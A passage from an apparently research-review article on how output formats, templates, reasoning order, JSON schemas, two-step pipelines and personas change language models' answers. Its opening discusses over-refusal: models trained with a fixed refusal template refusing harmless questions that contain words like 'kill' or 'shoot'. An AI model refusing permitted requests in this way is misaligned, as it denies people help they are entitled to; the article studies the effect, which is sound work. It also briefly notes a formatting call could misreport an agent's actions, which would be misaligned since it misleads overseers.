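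Kim and Kim suggest that the model comes to associate the template with refusing. In training, an explanation of why something is dangerous always followed the template, so once the model writes the template, it is likely to refuse. If a word like "shoot" or "kill" is enough to make the model begin with the template, it can end up refusing a harmless question. As a made-up example, if the model began with the template on 55 percent of harmless questions, and refused 90 percent of the time when it did and 15 percent of the time when it didn't, it would refuse about 56 percent of harmless questions (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.15).

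If this explanation is right, the harm depends on which examples contain the template. Kim and Kim apparently added the phrase only to the safety examples, so it distinguished them from the ordinary ones. If every reply in the training data had begun with "Thank you for asking!", the phrase would have carried no information about danger and might have been harmless. Nobody seems to have tested this. In practice, many templates are also used for only some kinds of message, as when a company has a fixed opening only for replies to complaints.

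Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of a single stock one helped. The model then answered 55 percent of the harmless questions in both sets, still below the result for explanations alone. In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 percent, while the shares for "drug", "kill" and "steal" questions hardly changed. The share for questions about money, however, fell from 60 to 42 percent even when the refusals were attached to a different word. Each word had only 50 test questions, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

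The position of the refusal sentence also mattered. Kim and Kim moved it from the beginning of the safe replies to the end and kept the rest as close to the original as possible. The share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered rose from 39 to 60 percent, and Mistral 7B's share rose from 49 to 60 percent.

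## Does the order and layout of written reasoning change the answer?

The position of written reasoning also matters, because a model that writes from left to right can use its reasoning to work out an answer only if the reasoning comes first.

A problem that Tam and colleagues print in their study makes this easy to see. A worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and has worked 45 hours. The same reply can have two layouts:

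- **Reasoning first:** 40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 1.2 × 10 = 12 an hour, and 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460. Answer: 460.
- **Answer first:** Answer: 460. 40 × 10 = 400. Overtime pays 1.2 × 10 = 12 an hour, and 5 × 12 = 60. 400 + 60 = 460.

With the reasoning first, 400 and 60 are already in the text when the model writes its answer, so it only has to add them. With the answer first, it has to do the whole calculation internally before it writes the first digit. If it leaves out the overtime rate and writes 450, the working that follows may well expose the mistake, but other software will still read 450 from the answer field.

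In symbols, let $e$ be the explanation that follows the decision $d$ in an answer-first layout. Then

$$P(d, e \mid q, f) = P(d \mid q, f)\,P(e \mid q, f, d).$$

Summing over every possible explanation leaves $P(d \mid q, f)$, so the words of the explanation don't affect the decision. The request for an explanation still might affect the decision, because it is part of $f$ and the model processes it before answering.

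### What answering first costs

The most extreme example is GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Last Letter task. In JSON mode, it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply and scored 1.8 percent. It scored 25.2 percent when the prompt asked for JSON but JSON mode was off, and 56.7 percent in freeform text. Tam and colleagues attribute the low JSON-mode score to the order of the fields. This is plausible because the task is hard to do in one step, but the unclear JSON-mode prompt that Kurt criticised may also have contributed.

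A model told to give only the answer may still reason first, and whether it does can depend on the form of the question. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), researchers told Qwen3 32B not to think and gave it the same mathematics questions in three forms: multiple choice, a proposed answer to confirm or reject, and an open question. The model gave bare answers most readily when it had a proposed answer to check, and never when the question was open.

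The wording of the request also matters. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared how much 29 models gained from written reasoning over a bare answer. Rewording the request for the bare answer reversed which model gained more in 13.2 percent of model pairs on GSM8K and 9.3 percent on MATH-500. When the researchers forced a bare answer instead of requesting one, accuracy varied less with the wording for 28 of the 29 models on each benchmark. Much of the effect of wording seems to come from how much the model works out before it answers.

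### Models that need not write from left to right

Ordinary language models produce text in reading order, so putting the answer first also forces them to compute it first. Masked diffusion language models don't have this restriction. Such a model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and leaves the rest blank for later steps. It can therefore fill in the reasoning before the answer, even if the answer appears first in the reply.

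Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared the two kinds of model on 1,000 problems they created. For each problem, the model had to find three or four numbers in a long passage of irrelevant text and use them to calculate a formula such as $(X+Y) \times Z$. The diffusion model was the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. The researchers also tested LLaDA filling in its blanks strictly from left to right.

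| Model and order of writing | Reasoning first (%) | Answer first (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, left to right | 91.8 | 29.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0 | 57.3 | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 |

On GSM8K, LLaDA reached about 55 percent in either order, while Qwen scored only about 23 percent when it answered first.

The timing of LLaDA's answers fits the explanation. It filled in the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for simple sums, after 63 for the formula above, and after 203 for the hardest formula. When forced to work from left to right, it always filled in the answer within about 14 steps. But waiting didn't help with the hardest formula, which LLaDA almost never got right.

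The last row of the table suggests that LLaDA's freedom to write in any order explains only part of its stability. Forcing LLaDA to write from left to right increased its loss by about 5 points, but Qwen's loss was 51 points larger than LLaDA's. Most of that gap must come from other differences between the two models, such as their training. Qwen also started with a higher score, so it could lose more points. Dream, a diffusion model derived from an ordinary language model, lost much more than LLaDA on GSM8K when it had to answer first. Yu and colleagues think that Dream inherited a dependence on order. A model that can compute in one order and display in another does seem to lose less, but the comparison within LLaDA gives a better estimate of how much less.

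### Answers that settle early

If a model needs its reasoning to reach an answer, the answer should change while it reasons. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They let models reason normally, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence, marked it as finished and had the models answer at once. They also had the models answer without reasoning. This gave them a series of answers to each question, from a model's immediate guess to its final reply.

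Qwen3 4B changed its answer at some point on only 32 percent of questions. After the last change, it wrote about 760 more tokens of reasoning on average. These figures are averages over very different tasks. The table shows how often the answer never changed, where a brief change that the model soon reversed still counts as a change.

| Task | Qwen3 4B (%) | GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning effort (%) |
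|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 87.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19.4 | 9.9 |

The finding is consistent with the large losses in arithmetic because a model has usually chosen which tool to call before it writes anything, but has rarely solved a mathematics problem by then.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on how often the order of reasoning and answer changes the answer. The model's immediate guess is close to what it would say in an answer-first layout, and its last answer is what it says after reasoning. If the answer never changed in between, the two are the same. Moving the answer to the front should therefore change at most about 2 percent of Qwen3 4B's tool choices, 41 percent of its multiple-choice answers and 81 percent of its numerical answers. The true figures will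 be lower, since a model can change its answer and then return to the first one. The limits are rough because an actual answer-first prompt would be worded differently from an interruption.

The effect of a layout change may also depend on where in the reasoning it falls. Suppose a model reaches its answer in the third of ten sentences. A template that drops the second sentence might keep it from reaching that answer. Turning the last seven sentences into bullets may well have no effect, because the model has already found the answer by then.

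The best support for this comes from deleting the later reasoning, a more drastic change than reformatting it. Datta and colleagues trained a simple detector to tell from the model's internal activations when its answer had settled. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per question in Qwen3 4B and lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points, though the share of individual answers that changed may be larger.

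But the answer is "settled" only given the text the model actually wrote. Each interrupted answer depends on the sentences before it, and the later sentences happened to agree with the answer the model would already have given. Different sentences in the same place could still have changed that answer. A developer who changes the layout late in the reasoning can expect the answer to stay the same only if the new layout doesn't also change the conclusion of the written reasoning.

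### Acting first and explaining later

Experiments on driving show most clearly how strongly a conclusion in the text can steer a decision. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a camera image and choose an action, such as turning right to leave a car park. Normally the model described the scene, reasoned about it and then acted. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with a fixed passage that always recommended a right turn, its F1 score for navigation, a measure of accuracy, fell from 72.1 to 11.8 percent. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the directions, changing "turn left" to "turn right", and the score was 16.8 percent. The model mostly followed the altered text in both tests, even though the image was unchanged.

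Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same material in the opposite order, so that it acted first and explained afterwards. The score rose to 74.5 percent, against 73.5 for a model trained without written reasoning. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the model that acted first succeeded 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.1 for the one that reasoned first and 62.0 for one without reasoning.

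These pairs of models differ in their training as well as in the order of their output, but two other comparisons used the same weights for both orders. A driving model trained on an equal mix of both orders scored 71.7 percent when told to reason first and 74.0 percent when told to act first. Two general-purpose video models, with only the prompt changed, scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher on all three benchmarks when they answered first.

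This is the reverse of what happens in arithmetic. It also goes against the view that format effects depend on timing and capacity, which predicts that putting the answer before the reasoning does harm. The tasks probably differ because an overtime calculation has intermediate results that the model needs to write down, while a picture of a junction already contains everything the decision requires, and describing it in words can leave things out or add distractions. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning first helped a weaker version of their model, which had only begun to learn how to connect images with text. That version scored 68.9 percent with reasoning and 63.7 percent without. The quality of the text mattered too. The strong model scored 73.9 percent even when it reasoned first, if its reasoning was shortened to keep only the relevant road signs and markings.

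So neither order works best for every task, and a developer who swaps the two fields to make an app easier to read may lose or gain accuracy. The size of the change also depends on the decision. When the mixed model plotted a path to a target, its average error was 1.87 metres if it reasoned first and 1.83 metres if it acted first, a negligible difference.

### Rearranging text that already exists

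In all of these comparisons, changing the order of the output could also change what the model wrote. Another way to study order is to rearrange finished text, so that the content stays the same.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) randomly shuffled the lines of reasoning written by three open models, added "Thus, the answer is" and let the model that wrote the reasoning complete the sentence. Accuracy on AIME mathematics problems hardly changed. It stayed at 78.0 percent for OLMo 3.1 32B, went from 91.3 to 90.9 percent for GPT-OSS 120B and from 88.7 to 89.7 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. Even shuffling all the individual words left OLMo and DeepSeek about as accurate as before, although GPT-OSS fell to 62.2 percent.

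The paper's summary reports a loss of less than half a point from shuffling lines, but the detailed results for programming problems show losses of 2.5, 6.9 and 9.6 points. Reasoning about a program often includes draft code, and putting its lines in the wrong order makes it a different program, so shuffling may change the content as well as the presentation.

The mathematics result is also narrower than it sounds, because the model had written the reasoning in the normal order before it was shuffled. The text usually contained the final answer, so the model may only have had to find it. When Chen and colleagues masked every digit in the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. The model wasn't simply picking the most frequent candidate, though, since adding sentences that gave a false answer three times as often as the true one appeared made no difference. The experiment is good evidence that a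 model can find an answer in shuffled reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem by writing its steps in a different order.

#### Which source comes last

Order matters much more when two pieces of text disagree. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, created such conflicts by editing the passages that a question depends on. In one example, they changed the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model read the edited passage and wrote its reasoning. The researchers then restored the original passage, left the reasoning in place, and asked the model for its answer. The answer showed whether the model followed the restored passage or its earlier reasoning.

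Models received the same material in two arrangements. In the first, the model continued from its own reasoning, which came after the passage, and gave a short answer. In the second, a new request contained the question, the old reasoning and then the passage. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages, GPT-OSS 20B followed the evidence in 24 percent of conflicts with the first arrangement and 78 percent with the second. Across three models and two question sets, the difference ranged from 30 to 61 percentage points.

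These arrangements also differ in their instructions and in whether the reasoning appears as the model's own thoughts or as part of the user's message. To isolate order, Li and colleagues kept the new request and only swapped the passage and the reasoning, putting the reasoning last. Google's Gemma 4 E4B then followed the evidence about 36 points less often, and Qwen3 14B about 27 to 31 points less often. The swap accounts for 60 to 91 percent of the gap between the two arrangements in these models. It had a smaller effect on GPT-OSS 20B, 7 points on one set and 20 on the other.

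When the reasoning and the passage agreed, the arrangement made little difference. GPT-OSS and Gemma answered 88 to 97 percent of such questions correctly either way, and the new request lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points. A developer who tested the arrangements only on consistent material might miss the difference, which would appear later, for example when a customer's records changed after the model had started work on them.

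Li and colleagues also found that a model depends mostly on the last line of its reasoning. For Qwen3 4B and 14B, keeping only that line gave accuracy within 2 points of the full text, while removing it lowered accuracy by 3 to 8.5 points. When the reasoning conflicted with the evidence, Qwen3 14B followed the evidence 13 percent of the time if told to check the reasoning against the passage, and 14 percent of the time without that instruction. Letting the model reason again, with its old conclusions labelled as possibly outdated, raised this to 87 percent. A template that ends the reasoning with a one-line conclusion is therefore riskier than it looks, because the model may give that line more weight than everything above it.

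### Layout alone

No published experiment seems to compare layouts such as bullets, paragraphs, numbered steps and headings in a model's own reasoning while keeping the content and length fixed. The studies above changed the order of the material, which affects what the model has available when it answers. Putting a bullet in front of a sentence leaves the same material available, so its effect could be much smaller.

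Testing whether layout changes the answer would take two experiments. In the first, a script would convert finished reasoning from paragraphs to bullets, word for word, and the model would complete the answer from each version. This would show whether the model reads the two layouts differently. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that layout would make little difference in mathematics, since deleting every letter from the reasoning and leaving only numbers and symbols lowered scores by only 1.3 points. In the second experiment, the model would write its own reasoning as bullets or paragraphs, as it does in practice. But a model asked for bullets may also write shorter sentences and leave out the links between steps, so the content could change along with the layout. Comparing the results would show how much of any effect comes from the layout itself and how much from the changes in content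 it causes.

The nearest evidence so far concerns field names. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) had seven open models solve arithmetic problems in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Le kept the order and number of fields and the software that enforced the format the same, and changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show all its reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K changed by a statistically significant amount in all seven models, ranging from −12.1 to +7.8 points.

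The field name is text that comes just before the model's reasoning, and here it was an instruction, so renaming the field changed more than the layout, though a person would probably see the name as a label. Le's set-up also created a mismatch, because the prompt still described the field as "steps" while the software forced the model to write the longer name. The losses disappeared when the prompt used the longer name too. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, scored 60.5 percent with "steps" in both places, 48.5 percent with the mismatch, and 68.5 percent with the longer name in both.

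| Model | "steps" in both places (%) | Long name enforced only (%) | Long name in both places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B version) | 63.4 | 69.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.8 |

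When the names matched, six of the seven models scored 3 to 14 points higher with the longer name, and Qwen2.5 3B scored 2 points lower. On MATH-500, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but the DeepSeek model lost 17.8 points when the names were mismatched and gained 5.6 when they matched. A fairer test of layout would compare labels that carry no instruction, such as "steps" and "working", and use the same label in the prompt and the enforced format.

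## Does deciding first and formatting afterwards restore neutrality?

If a format affects a decision because the model handles both at once, the obvious remedy is to let the model decide before it formats anything. The third view predicts that this removes most of the effect. Developers separate the two steps in three ways.

Suppose an app needs the answer to the overtime problem as a JSON object. With two separate calls, the software first sends only the problem, which the model solves in prose, and then sends the solution back with the format rules for the model to write the JSON. With a single reply in two parts, one request asks the model to solve the problem in prose, write a dividing line, and put the result in JSON below it. With hidden reasoning, the request contains both the problem and the format, and the model reasons at length in text the user doesn't see before it writes the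 JSON.

Only the two-call arrangement keeps the format request out of the model's input while it decides. In the other two, the request can still influence the reasoning.

*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes two calls for agents as well. The model first works with its tools and no required format, then must follow the format in a second call without tools. It therefore takes every action before the format applies, although it could still misreport those actions in the second call.

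### Accuracy with two calls

Lee and colleagues tried using two calls on the six open models in their study. The first call contained only the task, and the second contained the model's answer, the task and the format request. The table gives the change in accuracy from freeform output, averaged over the four formats and all versions of the format prompt. The first figure in each cell is for one call and the second is for two.

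| Model | GPQA Diamond (points) | MATH-500 (points) | ZebraLogic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6 / +1 | −7 / +2 | −7 / +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 / +7 | −8 / −1 | −11 / +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2 / +8 | −5 / +3 | +3 / +1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5 / +4 | −7 / +1 | −4 / +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 / +4 | −10 / 0 | −6 / +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 / −7 | −6 / +1 | +1 / +5 |

The prediction holds up well for accuracy. Using two calls instead of a single structured reply significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in only 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

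The evidence that this restores neutrality is less clear. Accuracy after the second call was higher than with freeform output in 15 of the 18 cells, by as much as 8 points. If the second call had only copied the answer, the two would have matched, apart from random variation. The largest gains are on GPQA Diamond, the smallest of the three sets, so luck may explain part of them. But the second call also showed the model the question again, which let it correct its answer. Correcting an answer is useful in an exam, but it still changes the decision. On a question with no right answer, the same process could replace one opinion with another.

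The second call can also ruin a correct answer. In one test, Qwen3 8B used a second call to convert its ZebraLogic answers to LaTeX. When the prompt described the format only by its grammar, accuracy was 36 points below freeform, slightly worse than with one call. When the prompt included solved examples, accuracy was 3 to 5 points above freeform. The first call was the same in both cases, so the conversion must have caused the loss.

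### Hidden reasoning

Turning on hidden reasoning raised the accuracy of single structured replies in 43 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 11. The average gain was 9.2 points, but some of that is unrelated to formats, because reasoning at length can improve freeform answers too. Compared with freeform output that also used hidden reasoning, which is a fairer baseline, average accuracy in the required formats was within 4 points for 17 of the 18 pairs of model and task. The models also reasoned for a similar length of time on a given question with or without a required format, with a correlation of 0.72.

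Most of the 11 losses were on ZebraLogic, and the format may not have caused them. OLMo 3 7B's freeform accuracy on these puzzles dropped from 69 to 52 percent when the model reasoned first. Lee and colleagues limited each reply to 8,192 tokens, so some replies were probably cut off before the model reached an answer.

For writing, by contrast, hidden reasoning did not close the quality gap when five models wrote directly in LaTeX, and it widened the gap for three of them. A likely reason is that hidden reasoning can settle the answer to a sum, but the model still chooses most of an essay's sentences while writing the LaTeX. Using two calls helped more, cutting Qwen3 32B's loss from 6.8 points to 0.5, but the model with the best freeform writing still lost 7.0 points, down from 15.7.

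Using one call to decide and another to format roughly doubles the number of tokens, according to Lee and colleagues, and the user has to wait for both. Hidden reasoning needs only one call but can use thousands of tokens. If fixed software can do the conversion, the second step adds almost no computation or delay.

### One reply in two parts

Fan tested the single reply in two parts on the hardest competition problems. The prompt told the model to think in natural language first, without worrying about formatting, and then to put its solution into JSON. Fan measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovered:

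$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{prose first}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{long schema}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{short prompt}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{long schema}}}.$$

Recovery was about 80 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87 percent for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o did better than it did with the short prompt, which Fan attributes to the extra guidance in the two-part instructions.

These figures overstate the benefit of waiting, because the JSON schema also changed. The model had to fill in the 25-field schema when it reasoned and formatted at once, but only a restatement, a list of steps and an answer when it reasoned first. The last column of the table shows Fan's results for a similarly short schema (an approach, a list of steps and an answer) with no prose beforehand. Those results come from a separate batch of runs.

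| Model | Short prompt (%) | Long schema at once (%) | Prose first, then short JSON (%) | Short JSON at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 47.1 |

Haiku did at least as well when it wrote the short JSON straight away, so the shorter schema can explain its whole recovery. This is plausible because most of its original loss came from running out of tokens. Writing prose first seems to add about 10 points for GPT-4o mini, but that model had lost almost nothing with the two-field JSON. A schema that begins with a free reasoning field already lets the model decide before it fills in the rest.

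Fan also had the models work in two rounds, first writing a solution and then submitting it with a tool call. Haiku scored 86 percent and GPT-4o mini scored 59 percent, each within a point of its freeform score in that comparison. GPT-4o scored 51 percent, 5 points below its freeform score. GPT-4o mini had done far worse when it had to call the tool immediately.

### What a second pass can change

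A model that copies an answer into a JSON field generates the text again, so it can change the answer, whereas a script that copies it can't. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes a test in which models had to copy a doctor's note word for word into a JSON field. The paper recommends using a script instead, which it describes as faster and more consistent.

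Larger edits leave more room for error. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited real documents from 52 fields of work and then reversed each edit. One task was to split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merge them again. Error-free editing would restore the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 96.8 percent of the content after one round trip of editing and reversal, and 80.9 percent after ten. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 94.2 and 73.1 percent.

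Most round trips did little harm, and about 80 percent of the total damage came from a few in which the score dropped by at least 10 points. A developer who checks only a handful of conversions could easily miss the problem. Almost all the models kept Python code intact, and GPT-5.4 preserved much more of short documents than of long ones. Putting a one-line answer into JSON is far easier than reorganising a ledger, so these figures are more useful as a warning about long reports than as an estimate for exam answers.

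#### Small changes in certainty

A rewrite can keep every topic and number but make a claim stronger or weaker. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether models notice this when they check a rewrite. In each of 80 passages, Kaliutau changed one qualifier, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the original meaning had been kept. They saw the altered sentence once in the otherwise unchanged passage and once in a passage where one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything else.

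The rewording made the models much more likely to approve the altered claim, raising the approval rate by 23 points for GLM 5.3 Flash and by 60 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek approved one passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A short checklist covering certainty, frequency, cause and similar points reduced these mistakes to at most one per model, except in Gemma 4 31B, which still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. The test included no full paraphrases that preserved the meaning, so it doesn't measure how many good rewrites the checklist would reject.

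The rewriting itself also seems to have changed the meaning. Kaliutau had told the rewriting model to keep all facts and qualifications, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they prepared their warm training replies. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them, though it did not establish that all 20 were errors. Still, advice that changes from "you may want to see a doctor" to "you should see a doctor" has changed in substance.

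#### Limiting the damage

One way to limit such changes is to keep the model from rewriting the text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) used a second pass to find personal details that the first had missed in medical notes. When the second pass rewrote the notes freely, it sometimes added commentary or condensed the text too much, and the number of false alarms ranged from 532 to 1,524 over three runs. Requiring JSON output eliminated this failure. So a strict format can make a second pass safer, even though it might have lowered accuracy in the first.

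A developer can also measure the error rate of the second pass directly. The draft and the formatted version come from the same run, so any difference between their decisions arose in the conversion. There is no need to rerun the question to separate the effect from random variation. If $n$ representative conversions contain no changed decision, the 95 percent upper limit on the true error rate is

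$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 conversions without a mismatch, the mismatch rate is probably below 0.1 percent. If a script finds a mismatch during use, it can repeat the conversion and keep the original decision. Repeating the whole process until the output is readable would favour decisions that are easy to format.

Deciding first and formatting afterwards requires a first draft that contains a clear decision. An exam answer usually does, but advice about a quarrel may not, as with some of the free-form replies to the Reddit posts. If the draft is sympathetic but takes no side, and the template has a mandatory "Verdict" field, the second call has to choose a side. The model then makes the decision during formatting, which the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

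#### Should the second call see the question?

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) show that a model can lose much of its accuracy when a task is split across several calls and the later calls can't see the original problem. In their tests on mathematics problems, the first call might only list the quantities in the problem. Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems when each later call saw only the previous call's output, 55.5 percent when every call also saw the original problem, and 79.5 percent in a single call. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37 points when the later calls couldn't see the problem.

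The later calls in these pipelines still had to solve the problem, often from notes that left out necessary information. In one version, also telling the first call to record the relationships between the quantities cut Gemma 3 12B's loss from 36.5 to 7.0 points. A second call that only converts a finished answer has nothing left to solve. Withholding the question from that call should make it less likely to change the decision, but would also prevent it from correcting a mistake. Lee and colleagues always included the task in the second call, so their results don't show how large this trade-off is.

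### Formatted replies in later turns

Even after a perfect conversion, a formatted reply that stays in the conversation can affect the next decision. Let $h$ be the plain reply to the first question $q_1$, $h'$ the same reply as a table, and $q_2$ the next question. The second decision $d_2$ comes from $P(d_2 \mid q_1, h, q_2)$ if the conversation contains the plain reply and from $P(d_2 \mid q_1, h', q_2)$ if it contains the table. These distributions need not be equal.

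This is the same kind of change as a new layout in a prompt, which affects even large models somewhat. The tests of prompt layout used single prompts, so the effect in a long conversation could be smaller or larger. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) describes a more extreme example, in which a small model has to repeat a fixed answer. The model repeated it exactly in nine out of nine attempts when the answer was on a bare line, but in none out of nine when the same answer was in quotation marks or a JSON field. This tested copying in one system, not decisions, but the wrapping alone changed what the model wrote next.

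A model's earlier replies can also act as examples. After several answers in JSON, it may keep using JSON without being asked, and would then be back to reasoning and formatting at the same time.

Software can avoid this by keeping two versions of each reply, a formatted one for the user and a plain one for the model's conversation history. This works less well if the user refers to the format, for instance by asking for a change to the third row of a table, because the model then needs the table in its input.

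### Deciding first, then adding a persona

The same method could in principle work for tone. A model would first answer or refuse without a persona, and a second call would rewrite the reply in the persona's voice. No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this on refusals or on questions with no right answer.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test in *Principled Personas*. They gave nine open models 27 tasks with right answers and assigned them personas with details that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour. These details significantly affected accuracy on 14 to 59 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. In a method called Refine, the model first answered without a persona and then revised its answer while adopting one.

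Refine did not help the smaller models and tended to make their results worse. In the two largest, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, it brought accuracy with irrelevant personas closer to accuracy without a persona. This fits the idea that a model with more capacity can change its manner without changing its decision. But the second prompt asked for a revision, which can lead the model to reconsider its answer. An instruction to change only the wording might have worked better, including in the small models.

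Refine also made some relevant personas less effective. Accuracy followed a persona's stated level of education or expertise less closely, probably because the first answer anchored the second. This is an advantage for someone who wants only a change of voice, but a drawback for someone who wants a simulated schoolchild to make a schoolchild's mistakes.

Other systems use a similar order to protect facts. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) separates details such as order numbers and product names from a text, applies the style, and then uses fixed software to put them back. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a model that first checks a list of claims and then writes them up in a requested style, such as polite or satirical. Even if an order number is restored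 exactly, restyling could still change "we may refund you" to "we will refund you", so the verdict would need the same protection.

Researchers could test this directly by collecting one neutral reply to each of several thousand requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, and having the model rewrite each reply in several personas in a second call. They would then count how often rewriting turned a refusal into an answer or the reverse, or changed a recommendation. Running the second call both with and without the original request would also show whether seeing the request leads the model to decide again.
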